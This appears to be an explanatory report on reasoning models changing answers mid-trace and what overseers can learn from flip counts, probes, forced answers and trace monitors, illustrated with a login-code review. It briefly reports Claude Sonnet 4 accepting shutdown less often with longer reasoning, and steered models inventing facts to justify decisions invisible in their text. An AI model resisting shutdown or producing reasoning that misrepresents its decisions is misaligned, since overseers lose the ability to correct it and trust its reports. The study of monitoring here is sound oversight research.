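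The trick depends on the reasoner not knowing that *t* is true. Suppose the reasoner gives *x* and *t* each a 50% probability and treats them as independent. Learning that *x* implies *t* lowers the probability of *x* to 33%. Learning *t* then returns it to 50%, because if *t* is true, the implication holds whether or not *x* is true. The manipulator can even reveal *t* later, because there are always more theorems to use.

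A fast enough reasoner can protect itself by proving the theorems before the manipulator reveals them, as long as it doesn't reorder its own search in response to the manipulator. Using the extra speed to predict the manipulator's next theorem does not work. Demski later sketched an argument for this, which also shows that the manipulator doesn't need to look for especially damaging theorems. It can go through all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order and reveal that *x* implies each one, which eventually drives the reasoner's belief in *x* towards zero if *x* is undecidable.

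Logical inductors avoid endless swings because they don't form beliefs by conditioning on theorems in this way. Their prices settle no matter what order an algorithm publishes the theorems in, since a trader could profit from endless swings whatever caused them.

### A Bayesian that nobody can push around for ever

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian reasoner that also escapes, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how it works. The reasoner treats each theorem it sees as a random draw. Every possible statement has some chance of being drawn, unless it contradicts earlier draws by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's probability for *x* is the chance that *x* is drawn at some point. When it sees a theorem, it updates on the theorem having been drawn at that place in the sequence, which is more specific than the theorem being true.

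Suppose the lottery gives *x* a 1% chance on each draw and "not *x*" a 2% chance. Until the theorems seen so far settle whether *x* is true, either could be drawn next, so the reasoner's belief in *x* stays between 1% and 98%, whichever theorems a manipulator picks.

The belief also settles, and its final value depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. Some finite pool of statements holds nearly all of the lottery's probability. After some time, the reasoner has seen every connection among these statements that the theorems will ever reveal. A later theorem can then affect *x* only through statements outside the pool, and the lottery will almost certainly draw *x* or "not *x*" before it draws any of those.

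Eisenstat's solution has drawbacks. The chances in the lottery add up to 100%, so at most a hundred statements can have a chance of 1% or more. For almost all statements, the permitted range is so wide that belief can still swing between near-certainty that the statement is true and near-certainty that it is false before it settles. The reasoner also never becomes suspicious, so even after a hundred one-sided theorems it still expects the next to be an ordinary draw.

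The lottery also fits poorly with how mathematicians judge open problems. Many doubt that P equals NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), partly because so many of the ways it could have been true have failed. That reasoning depends on mathematical facts being fixed in advance and connected, rather than being a series of draws as in the lottery.

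Demski worried less about a manipulator than about a reasoner misleading itself. Its own search determines which consequences it discovers first, and an unlucky run of discoveries could move its belief just as a manipulator would. The fixed-order argument shows that this can happen without a manipulator, although an order in which every theorem bears on the same *x* is unusual. It is not yet known how often ordinary searches cause large swings in belief, or how a Bayesian should choose what to prove next.

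The code review could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the model notices that the change is unsafe only if an attacker can reuse an expired login token. It finds that unlikely and becomes more confident that the change is safe. After several such steps, it might answer "safe" without testing whether an expired token works. If it had run that test first, it could have answered "unsafe" for the same code. An overseer who can read the trace can look for consequences that the model used as evidence but never checked. Language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so only experiments can show whether people can steer them like this.

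### Questions that can be finished

All these theorems concern unbounded questions, for which nobody can calculate in advance how much work will be enough. Many practical questions are bounded. For example, a reasoner can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, the estimate for the sum of twenty digits moved up and down but was final after the twentieth proof. Proving the digits in another order would have changed the intermediate estimates but not the total.

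"Is this change to the login code safe?" is close to an unbounded question, since there is no obvious limit to the attacks someone might think of. The team can finish if it settles for a narrower, bounded question, such as whether the change passes a particular set of 200 tests. Once the team has run all 200 correctly, more thought should not change the answer.

Some bounded questions have too many cases to check in practice. A keyboard with 95 characters allows about 4 × 10³⁹ passwords of 20 characters, and trying a billion a second would take about 10²³ years. A model that has to judge how the code treats all of them must therefore rely on argument, as it would with an unbounded question.

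An "unsafe" verdict on the login code is also easier to confirm than a "safe" one. One working attack shows that the change is unsafe, just as seeing a program stop shows that it stops. Showing that the change is safe takes a proof that covers every possible input, which software can check if someone manages to write it. When the model answers "unsafe" at minute 10, the overseer can ask for an attack and try it on a test copy of the system. If the attack works, the model's return to "safe" at minute 30 is a mistake, no matter how much reasoning led to it. If the model can't produce an attack, the question remains open.

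## How often do reasoning models change their answers, and for better or worse?

Any count of flips has to obey a simple accounting rule. When a model answers the same questions at two points in its reasoning,

change in right answers = corrective flips − harmful flips

Changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose a model has 70 of 100 answers right after 2 minutes and 75 right after 10. That 5-point gain could come from correcting 5 wrong answers and losing no right ones, or from correcting 25 and losing 20. In the first case the overseer has good reason to prefer the newer answer, but in the second a newer answer is only slightly more likely to be right than the one it replaced.

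The rule also shows that the flip counts in *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) can't be correct as described. Zhou, Ling and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 60 competition problems and recorded its answer every 500 tokens, up to 16,000. From 1,000 tokens onwards, they report 142 corrective and 31 harmful flips, which would be a net gain of 111 right answers on 60 problems. Repeated flips can't explain this, because corrective and harmful flips have to alternate on any one problem, so each problem can add at most one to the net gain. Their accuracy figures imply a gain of about 16 problems over the whole range. The flip counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often reasoning does harm.

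### Most second thoughts confirm the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what models do after they write down an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model marked every line of a trace that contained a candidate answer, and a program checked whether each candidate was right. People who reviewed 426 of these marks accepted 94% of them. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

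More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first candidate answer to the final one, depending on the model, although the text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens. Since accuracy rose in all eight models, changes from wrong to right must have outnumbered changes from right to wrong in each, but not by much.

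These percentages understate how often models correct their mistakes, because most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of the first answers were wrong, so further reasoning must have corrected at least a fifth of those to gain 3.8 points. If it also made 1% of the right answers wrong, it corrected nearly a quarter of the wrong ones. Stopping at the first candidate still used 70% of the usual tokens, so these answers were not snap judgements.

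The models also distributed their checking badly, producing more reflections on easy problems than on hard ones, where they used most of their tokens to reach a first answer.

Training seems to improve first answers more than revisions. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The researchers then varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction, from none to all, but this didn't change how well the models corrected themselves. In every version, the candidate after a wrong one was right about 4% to 6% of the time.

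### What an ideal stop would gain

Caldarella and colleagues were much more pessimistic about long reasoning. They made the model answer once before it began reasoning and again after every line of its trace, then found the earliest point at which its answer was right. They use the term "harmful overthinking" for cases where the model was right at some point but wrong at the end. They compared the model's normal accuracy with its accuracy under an ideal stop, which always ends the reasoning at the first right answer.

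On six sets of questions about images, answers taken at the ideal stopping point scored 4 to 23 points higher than answers taken at the end of the reasoning, with an average gain of nearly 10 points. The gains were even larger for two text-only models.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Ideal stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
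| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

(Caldarella and colleagues give the largest gain as 21% in their abstract, but their own tables include these higher figures.)

The accuracy gained from an ideal stop equals the rate of harmful overthinking. An ideal stop gets a question right if any forced answer is right, while the full trace gets it right only if the last one is. The difference is the share of questions on which the model was right at some point but ended wrong, so neither figure is independent evidence for the other.

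Part of the disagreement with Kang and colleagues arises because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured the net change from the first written answer to the last. Caldarella and colleagues measured the change from the best point in each trace, which can only show losses. The table also shows a large net benefit from reasoning. Qwen3 scored 33 points higher on AIME after finishing its trace than when it answered at once, so its corrective flips far outnumbered its harmful ones. Even so, losses on a third of the problems are hard to reconcile with the view that models mostly confirm their first answer.

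### An answer key rewards lucky guesses

An ideal stop needs the answer key, because nothing else reveals which forced answer is the first right one. This lets it collect guesses that happened to be right. Take someone who knows nothing and picks at random among four options, ten times over. The chance of being right at least once is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The last guess is right only 25% of the time, so an ideal stop would raise accuracy by 69 percentage points. By the definition above, 69% of this guesser's answers would be counted as harmful overthinking, even though it only guesses. In the code review, an ideal stop was certain to be right because the model had given both possible answers, "safe" and "unsafe".

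A few independent guesses per question would be enough to produce the GPQA results. Suppose Qwen3 always got 41% of the questions right and guessed at random on the rest. It would finish with 56% right, as it did. If it had made two earlier guesses on each of the remaining questions, the ideal stop would gain 19 points, and with three it would gain 26. The actual gain was 22. Forced answers from one trace are not independent, since each builds on the same text, but Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 126 lines, with a forced answer after each.

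The AIME results are harder to attribute to luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues make a similar argument about their image questions. If the early right answers were random guesses, harmful overthinking should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions as on free-form ones, where a guess is less likely to succeed. But among questions that the models had answered correctly at some point, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones.

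This is evidence against pure guessing among options, but it doesn't settle how much of the effect is real. The two groups contain different questions, and a question can count as harmful overthinking only if the model ends up wrong, which happens more often on hard questions. A free-form question may also have only a few plausible answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model counts six missing bricks in a picture and later changes its answer to five. Someone guessing between five and six would be right half the time, even though the question lists no options.

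They also ran one model again with different random seeds and found that the first right answer came at a similar point. Much of that agreement would come from questions the model can answer immediately, though, and these are seldom the ones it gets wrong in the end. A language model that classified 4,842 of the harmful traces found mostly misread images and faulty logic, with few calculation errors. But it was told to find what had gone wrong after the last right answer, which assumes that the answer was more than a guess.

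An early lead for the right answer can mean little. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), another study of image questions, tracked the scores that a model gave to each option on questions it eventually got wrong. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead, with a score of 0.285 out of 1. After a quarter of the reasoning, a wrong option had taken the lead, and it kept that lead until the end. A calculation that assumes ideal stopping would count even this narrow early lead as a right answer that the model later lost.

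### Running the same reasoning again

A fairer test is to have the model continue several times from a point where it had the right answer. If it didn't reach that answer by chance, most continuations should keep it.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on a standard set of mathematics problems. They made the model answer every 512 tokens and took the first correct answer in each trace, provided it came within 2,048 tokens. This gave them 379 starting points, chosen without looking at how the traces ended. They then generated four new continuations from each point.

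On average, 3.6% of the continuations lost the right answer (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept it. The losses were concentrated at a few points. Twelve of the original traces had lost the right answer by the end, and new continuations from those twelve points were right only 48% of the time, compared with 98% elsewhere.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also calculated that stopping at the ideal point would gain 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, far below the gains that Caldarella and colleagues found. Harder questions don't seem to fully explain the difference. The small model finished with only 49% right on a set of olympiad problems, but it lost an early right answer in just 3.8% of traces.

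How often researchers force an answer probably matters more. Zhou, Rong and Lin checked at most a few early points in each trace, while Caldarella and colleagues checked every line, sometimes hundreds per trace. In 240 traces, Zhou, Rong and Lin found 5 lost answers when they checked every 1,024 or 512 tokens and 7 when they checked every 256. Those numbers are small, but extra checks can only add to the count. The 2,048-token limit lowers the count because it leaves out right answers that the model reached late and then lost.

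A further experiment shows that a single forced answer can mislead an overseer by showing a harmful flip that the model is about to undo. At 90 of the points where the small model was right, the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning that announced a mistake and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, only 32% were right. When they let the model continue, 93.6% of its final answers were right, compared with 94.4% without the false sentence.

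### Accuracy can fall without a single flip

The accounting rule works only if both counts cover the same questions. But researchers who study long reasoning often plot accuracy for only the traces still running after a given number of tokens. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the running traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

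Zhou, Rong and Lin measured how much of the usual decline in accuracy comes from finished traces leaving the group. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. The traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of finished traces, which were mostly right, lowered accuracy by 16.8. The researchers found the same cause wherever accuracy fell, across six models and two sets of problems. The evidence is weaker for very long traces. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, continuing traces gained an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8.

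This affects another result from Caldarella and colleagues. They report that about 100 steps after a model first gets the right answer, the chance that it is still right has fallen to about 20%. Only long traces get that far, and those tend to come from hard questions, so the decline doesn't mean that a typical right answer has an 80% chance of being lost if the model thinks for another 100 steps.

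### Outside mathematics, right answers are less secure

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, covered a wider range of tasks. They ran five open models on eight tests and forced the models to answer at points chosen by various stopping methods. For each correct answer, they checked how many of the later answers from the same trace were wrong. The ranges below cover the five models.

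| Test | Form of answer | Later answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Free-form mathematics | 1.6–5.2% |
| GSM8K | Free-form mathematics | 1.4–7.8% |
| AIME 2026 | Free-form mathematics | 0.8–9.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 6.0–13.1% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, science | 6.0–19.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice, common misconceptions | 10.1–16.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Computer programs | 8.3–17.9% |
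| HaluEval | Two options, spotting false statements | 3.1–20.6% |

Here the free-form questions had the most stable answers, the reverse of what Caldarella and colleagues found. The free-form tests are all mathematics, so the subject may explain the stability rather than the format. Either way, the low rates from mathematics don't carry over to other work. The login review is closer to the tasks in the bottom half of the table, although models write programs for LiveCodeBench and the reviewer has to judge one.

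Some of these losses are due to chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that has a 60% chance of being right at two points in its reasoning will sometimes be right at one and wrong at the other. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues picked random points in a sample of traces and generated eight answers at each. They then simulated a model whose chance of being right never falls as it reasons, and compared its drops with the real ones. The real drops were larger by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.6 for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Reasoning sometimes makes a right answer less likely, but the average effect is small.

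Random variation also inflates the ideal stop's score. Nguyen and colleagues forced answers at up to twelve different lengths and credited the ideal stop if any was right. Averaged over the five models, the gain was about 8 points on mathematics and science, 9 on programming and 11 on the two tests of factual accuracy. Programming tasks can't be solved by guessing among options, but the models wrote a new program at each length, and having up to twelve attempts helps even if stopping early has no benefit.

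Forced answers can change while the candidate answer in the model's written reasoning stays the same. In a close reading of 40 traces, Nguyen and colleagues found that this happened in about 40% of the switches between right and wrong. Whether the text or the forced answer better reflects what is happening inside the model is a separate question.

### When only failures get a second try

Some studies can't detect harmful flips because of their design. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and couldn't copy a published item. Other language models judged the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure and try again.

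The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. It could not have fallen, because the models revised only questions that had failed. In ordinary use, nobody tells the model which answers have failed, and it may revise good ones too.

Much of the gain could also come from simply having another try. If every new question had the same 23% chance of passing, a second attempt at the failures would raise the total to

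0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 41%

with no reflection at all. Weatherhead and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the kinds of mistakes. Among 120 failures that they could classify, 97 led to a new question with the same fault, such as copying an existing puzzle, even though the model had just explained what was wrong.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

When models change their answers, they don't always correct more than they spoil. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In some experiments they asked for a particular amount of reasoning, and in others they had each model answer the same question five times and sorted the responses by length.

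A typical question in tests of counting with distractions mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or program code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Opus 4 was right nearly every time. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was mathematical, and to about 80% when it was code. With five mathematical distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. By contrast, o3's accuracy was fairly stable, and with code it improved when the model was asked to reason more.

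Opus 4's quick answers were almost all correct, so revising them could do little except introduce errors. In the reasoning traces, the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything in the question.

Models had to predict students' grades from weak clues, such as how long they slept and studied. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time, which was the best guide, and more on sleep and stress. Some other models also got worse, but several showed no clear trend. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades largely solved the problem.

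**Logic puzzles** require the solver to keep track of many clues at once. For Opus 4, o3 and R1, longer responses to the same puzzle were correct less often. The length may not have caused the errors, since a model that has gone wrong may write more while trying to resolve a contradiction. Results were mixed when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, which is a better test of cause.

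Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their examples show that long reasoning can be harmful, even on questions a child could answer, but not that it is harmful in general.

Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no right answer in the usual sense. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for R1. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. Still, an overseer who tests a model's attitudes only at low reasoning effort could miss a change like Sonnet 4's.

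### Measuring flips in a current model

Opus 4 and o3 were leading models in mid-2025, but newer ones have since replaced them. The studies that track answers through a reasoning trace mostly used open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, partly because researchers can't cut and restart the hidden traces of commercial systems. The measured rates could be too high or too low for the model an overseer uses now.

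Comparing final answers at different effort settings doesn't require access to the trace. The software team could collect 200 past code changes that it now knows to be safe or unsafe, and have the model review each one at low and at high effort. If high effort corrects 30 wrong verdicts and changes 8 right ones to wrong, the team has good evidence that it helps on this kind of work. If it corrects 12 and gets 9 newly wrong, the net gain of 3 could easily be chance.

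The team should also run the low setting twice to estimate how many verdicts flip from randomness alone, since the model gets no extra time to think in the second run.

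## Does a written change of mind match a change inside the model?

Suppose the team can read the code reviewer's trace and finds this line shortly before minute 10: "Wait, let me reconsider what happens to expired tokens." The line may mark the moment when the model began to doubt its first verdict, or it may be a habit of phrasing picked up in training that has no effect on the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers compare the text with other evidence of what the model would answer at that point.

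### Three ways to read an unfinished answer

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these activations, such as the model's final answer. The alternatives are forced answering and a monitor model, which uses only the written trace.

*Reasoning Theater* used all three on traces from two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, answering four-option questions. On easy questions, a probe that combined activations from the whole trace so far predicted R1's final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A simpler probe that used the activations at a single token was right only 32% of the time, little better than chance. So when a probe finds no answer, the activations may still contain one that the probe missed.

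An accurate probe can also mislead, because it may detect the option a model is about to write rather than the one it has chosen. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They took traces that ended correctly and looked at the point just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. From the activations of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, though the model did not settle on it. Another probe, trained to find the final answer at the same points, was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance.

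On general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues found the reverse. A probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* was much better at predicting Qwen3-8B's final answer than at predicting the next option the model would mention. The two experiments differed in model, task and probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. On questions Qwen3-8B went on to get wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 12% of the time. An overseer can therefore use a high-confidence probe reading to predict what the model will answer, but not to judge whether that answer is right.

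### Does forcing create an answer?

To some extent it does. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that their forcing phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. Forced answers can also depend heavily on the text already written. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models shown a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy the answer stated in it. This may be why the false sentence that Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted made most forced answers wrong but few final ones. *OS-Pruner* (2026) also reports that some models, when cut off very early, keep reasoning in the answer section instead of answering immediately.

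But forced answers, even when wrong, can help predict how a model reasons without forcing. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 64 forced, immediate answers per question from each of three reasoning models, then let the models reason normally. On a set of competition problems, R1's most common immediate answer was right 3% of the time, compared with 77% after reasoning. Yet when a model's immediate answers were further from the answer it eventually reached, its normal reasoning trace was longer, by 21% to 43% in the main comparisons.

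The models took about as long to reach their first worked answer whether their guesses were near or far. The longer traces got their extra length afterwards, from rechecking. This makes it less likely that question difficulty explains both the worse guesses and the longer traces. Arbitrary guesses created by forcing an answer would also be unlikely to predict the extra rechecking.

In forecasting, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that when one model was forced to answer without reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. Forcing an answer takes less compute and approximates the model's usual answer in this setting, but an overseer who relied on it would get a different answer on about a third of the questions.

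### What a reader of the trace can miss

A monitor's instructions affect how soon it makes a prediction. *Reasoning Theater* used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Part of the monitor's delay relative to the probe therefore comes from those instructions.

The text also has to be complete. In the first run of *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the token limit cut off 31 traces before they reached an answer, and reasoning seemed to make the model less likely to settle on a wrong answer. That apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

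### Easy questions and hard ones

Performative reasoning is text that reads like deliberation although the model has already settled on its answer. In an example from *Reasoning Theater*, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the start, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

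In another example, about Python code, the probe first predicted the answer for an older version of the language. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

To measure this over many questions, the researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. A large gap between the two rates means the probe could read the answer much earlier than the monitor could.

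| Model | Easy recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's reasoning was largely performative on the easy questions, while on the hard ones the probe and the monitor improved together. The contrast is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones. That hard-question gap is less reliable, because the researchers trained the probes on easy questions and the GPT-OSS probe was only 51% accurate on hard ones. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the text keeps up with the model, since a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have the same slope as the monitor.

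Scalena and colleagues forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning and located the largest single rise in confidence, which they call the commitment boundary. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. It typically came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for one Gemma model, but 43% to 68% of the way through for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. After this point, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, with almost no effect on the forced answer.

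In a further test on GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in part of the trace. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary, and in 95% when they came after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because for the earlier changes the researchers also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have caught the errors. For the later changes, they left intact the original reasoning that led to the answer.

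In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) attempted a broader estimate with nine models and seven tests. At 62% of steps, their internal readout and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the right answer. But they counted the text as having reached the right answer as soon as that answer appeared anywhere in it, even if the model was only listing it as a possibility, which may explain some of the mismatch.

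Not every model decides early. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested for performative reasoning by measuring the probability of the final answer after successively longer parts of the trace. In nearly all the models tested, the probability kept rising towards the end, which suggests that these models were using the later text.

### Ending the trace when the probe is confident

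If a probe can tell that the answer has settled, software can stop the model there and save the remaining computation. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports saving up to 80% of tokens on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy. The body of the paper reports 68% and 50%, keeping 97% of R1's original accuracy in both cases. The two sets of figures use different thresholds for how confident the probe must be before the software stops the model. Those in the body use 95% for easy questions and 80% for hard ones.

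If a model that gets 90% of its answers right keeps 97% of its original accuracy, it falls to about 87%. Scalena and colleagues show that the loss of accuracy varies with the stopping rule and the task. On mathematics problems, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, which the probe had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of tokens. Scalena and colleagues warn that stopping even a small share of traces too early may be unacceptable when individual answers carry high stakes.

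### How much is a "wait" worth?

*Reasoning Theater* also compared written reconsiderations with the probe's confidence. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on easy questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. Reconsiderations made up 1.5% of steps in these traces and 3.3% in the others. They were about half as common when the probe stayed confident, which does not establish the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts.

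From the same figures, we can roughly estimate how much the overseer learns from a reconsideration. Before the overseer reads anything, a trace has a 41% chance of being a confident one. If both kinds of trace are equally long, a reconsideration picked at random has a 24% chance of coming from a confident trace. "Wait, let me reconsider" is therefore weak evidence of doubt. A passage without reconsiderations is even weaker evidence of confidence. If reconsiderations occur independently, twenty steps without one raise the chance that the trace is confident from 41% to only about 50%.

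The timing of a written change of mind is even less informative. The researchers looked for large shifts in the probe's confidence within ten steps of each written turning point. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as at other times on easy questions, but not on hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the text sometimes seemed to change first. The results also depended on the size of the window and how large a change counted as a shift, so an overseer can't use the word "wait" to tell when the model changed internally.

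In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) give one reason why the word "wait" is ambiguous. They found that the probability of the right answer often rose in a sudden jump. "Wait" tended to introduce a new line of thought before the jump, but after it the model was generally rechecking an answer it had already reached.

Dang and colleagues tested whether a bad first guess causes some of this rechecking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on false statements about how many times a letter appears in particular words, then asked it to count the letters. Its traces were 28% longer than those of a control model trained on false statements about other words. Training on correct statements about words the model had previously guessed badly shortened the traces by 31%. A model may therefore write "wait" because its bad first guess conflicts with a calculation that is already correct.

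A model may also fail to adopt a revision after its trace identifies a real conflict, as *AhaPro* (2026) found in cases across eleven models. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that spontaneous changes of direction were rare and did not reliably improve answers. When the researchers added a cue to reconsider, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. Asking a model to reconsider may therefore be more useful than finding that it has written about reconsidering.

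### Decisions made before the trace begins

The code reviewer also has to decide whether to use a tool, such as a program that runs the team's tests. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained a probe to predict the decision from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it did not, the probe identified which was which more than 90% of the time in all four combinations of model and test.

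This doesn't prove that the models had already decided. Some prompts may make the choice obvious, for instance by offering no tools, and a probe could detect that. The probe also became less accurate about 5% of the way into the trace before recovering. Its predictions at the start matched those at the end more than 80% of the time, so the models may have really changed their minds in some of the remaining cases. Datta and colleagues found similar stability with forced answers, which almost never changed when a model was choosing a tool.

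To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models by adding a pattern to their activations as they ran. The pattern was the average difference in activations between cases with and without tool use. At full strength, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. A pattern from an unrelated task reversed none. But the researchers steered throughout the trace, so the experiment shows that the pattern influences the decision, not that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

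The steered traces are more troubling for an overseer, because a reader couldn't tell from the text that steering had caused the decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", the only available tool could change the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In one set of tests that steered Qwen3-4B towards using tools, two judge models classified 58 traces with reversed decisions the same way. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the new decision.

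Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that small models without special training in long reasoning made up similar claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Before any reasoning, their probes predicted most yes-or-no answers well, but they did worse on logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help more.

An early answer can still change. Most answers stayed the same when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, but when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers to questions about historical anachronisms. Steering had much less effect on the one reasoning model they tested, so these results may not carry over to current systems.

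For the login review, the team would learn more from testing an expired token than from counting how often the model wrote "wait". If the team runs an open model, it can also test whether the line about expired tokens affected the verdict, by generating several continuations from just before the line and several from just after it. If both sets reach "unsafe" equally often, the line probably had little effect. The team can't run this test on a commercial model's hidden trace, and a summary of the trace may leave out the hesitation.

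## Is an unstable answer more likely to be wrong?

A team that can't see a model's trace can still run the same review several times and compare the verdicts. If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove the verdict is right, because all the runs may contain the same mistake.

Statisticians divide error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. Suppose two models each give the wrong verdict on 40% of code reviews. One is scattered, so on any change it has a 60% chance of being right each time it runs. The other repeats its verdicts, so it always gets the same 60% of changes right and the other 40% wrong.

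| | Scattered model | Repeating model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts in a single run | 40% | 40% |
| Two runs disagree | 48% | 0% |
| Wrong after a majority vote of 25 runs | 15% | 40% |

After a few reviews, the team can tell that the scattered model is unreliable because its answers differ, and voting removes much of its error. The repeating model gives the same answer every time, so the team would learn nothing from running it again.

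### How much of the error is inconsistency?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error in real models. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They start from

error = bias² + variance

and define error-incoherence as the variance, summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if every error repeats and 1 if every error comes from inconsistency.

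They calculate this in several ways, with similar results. The simplest case uses the Brier score, summed over the answer options, for a model that gives one answer per run. The error is then twice the share of wrong answers, and the variance is the chance that two runs disagree, so

error-incoherence = chance that two runs disagree / (2 × error rate)

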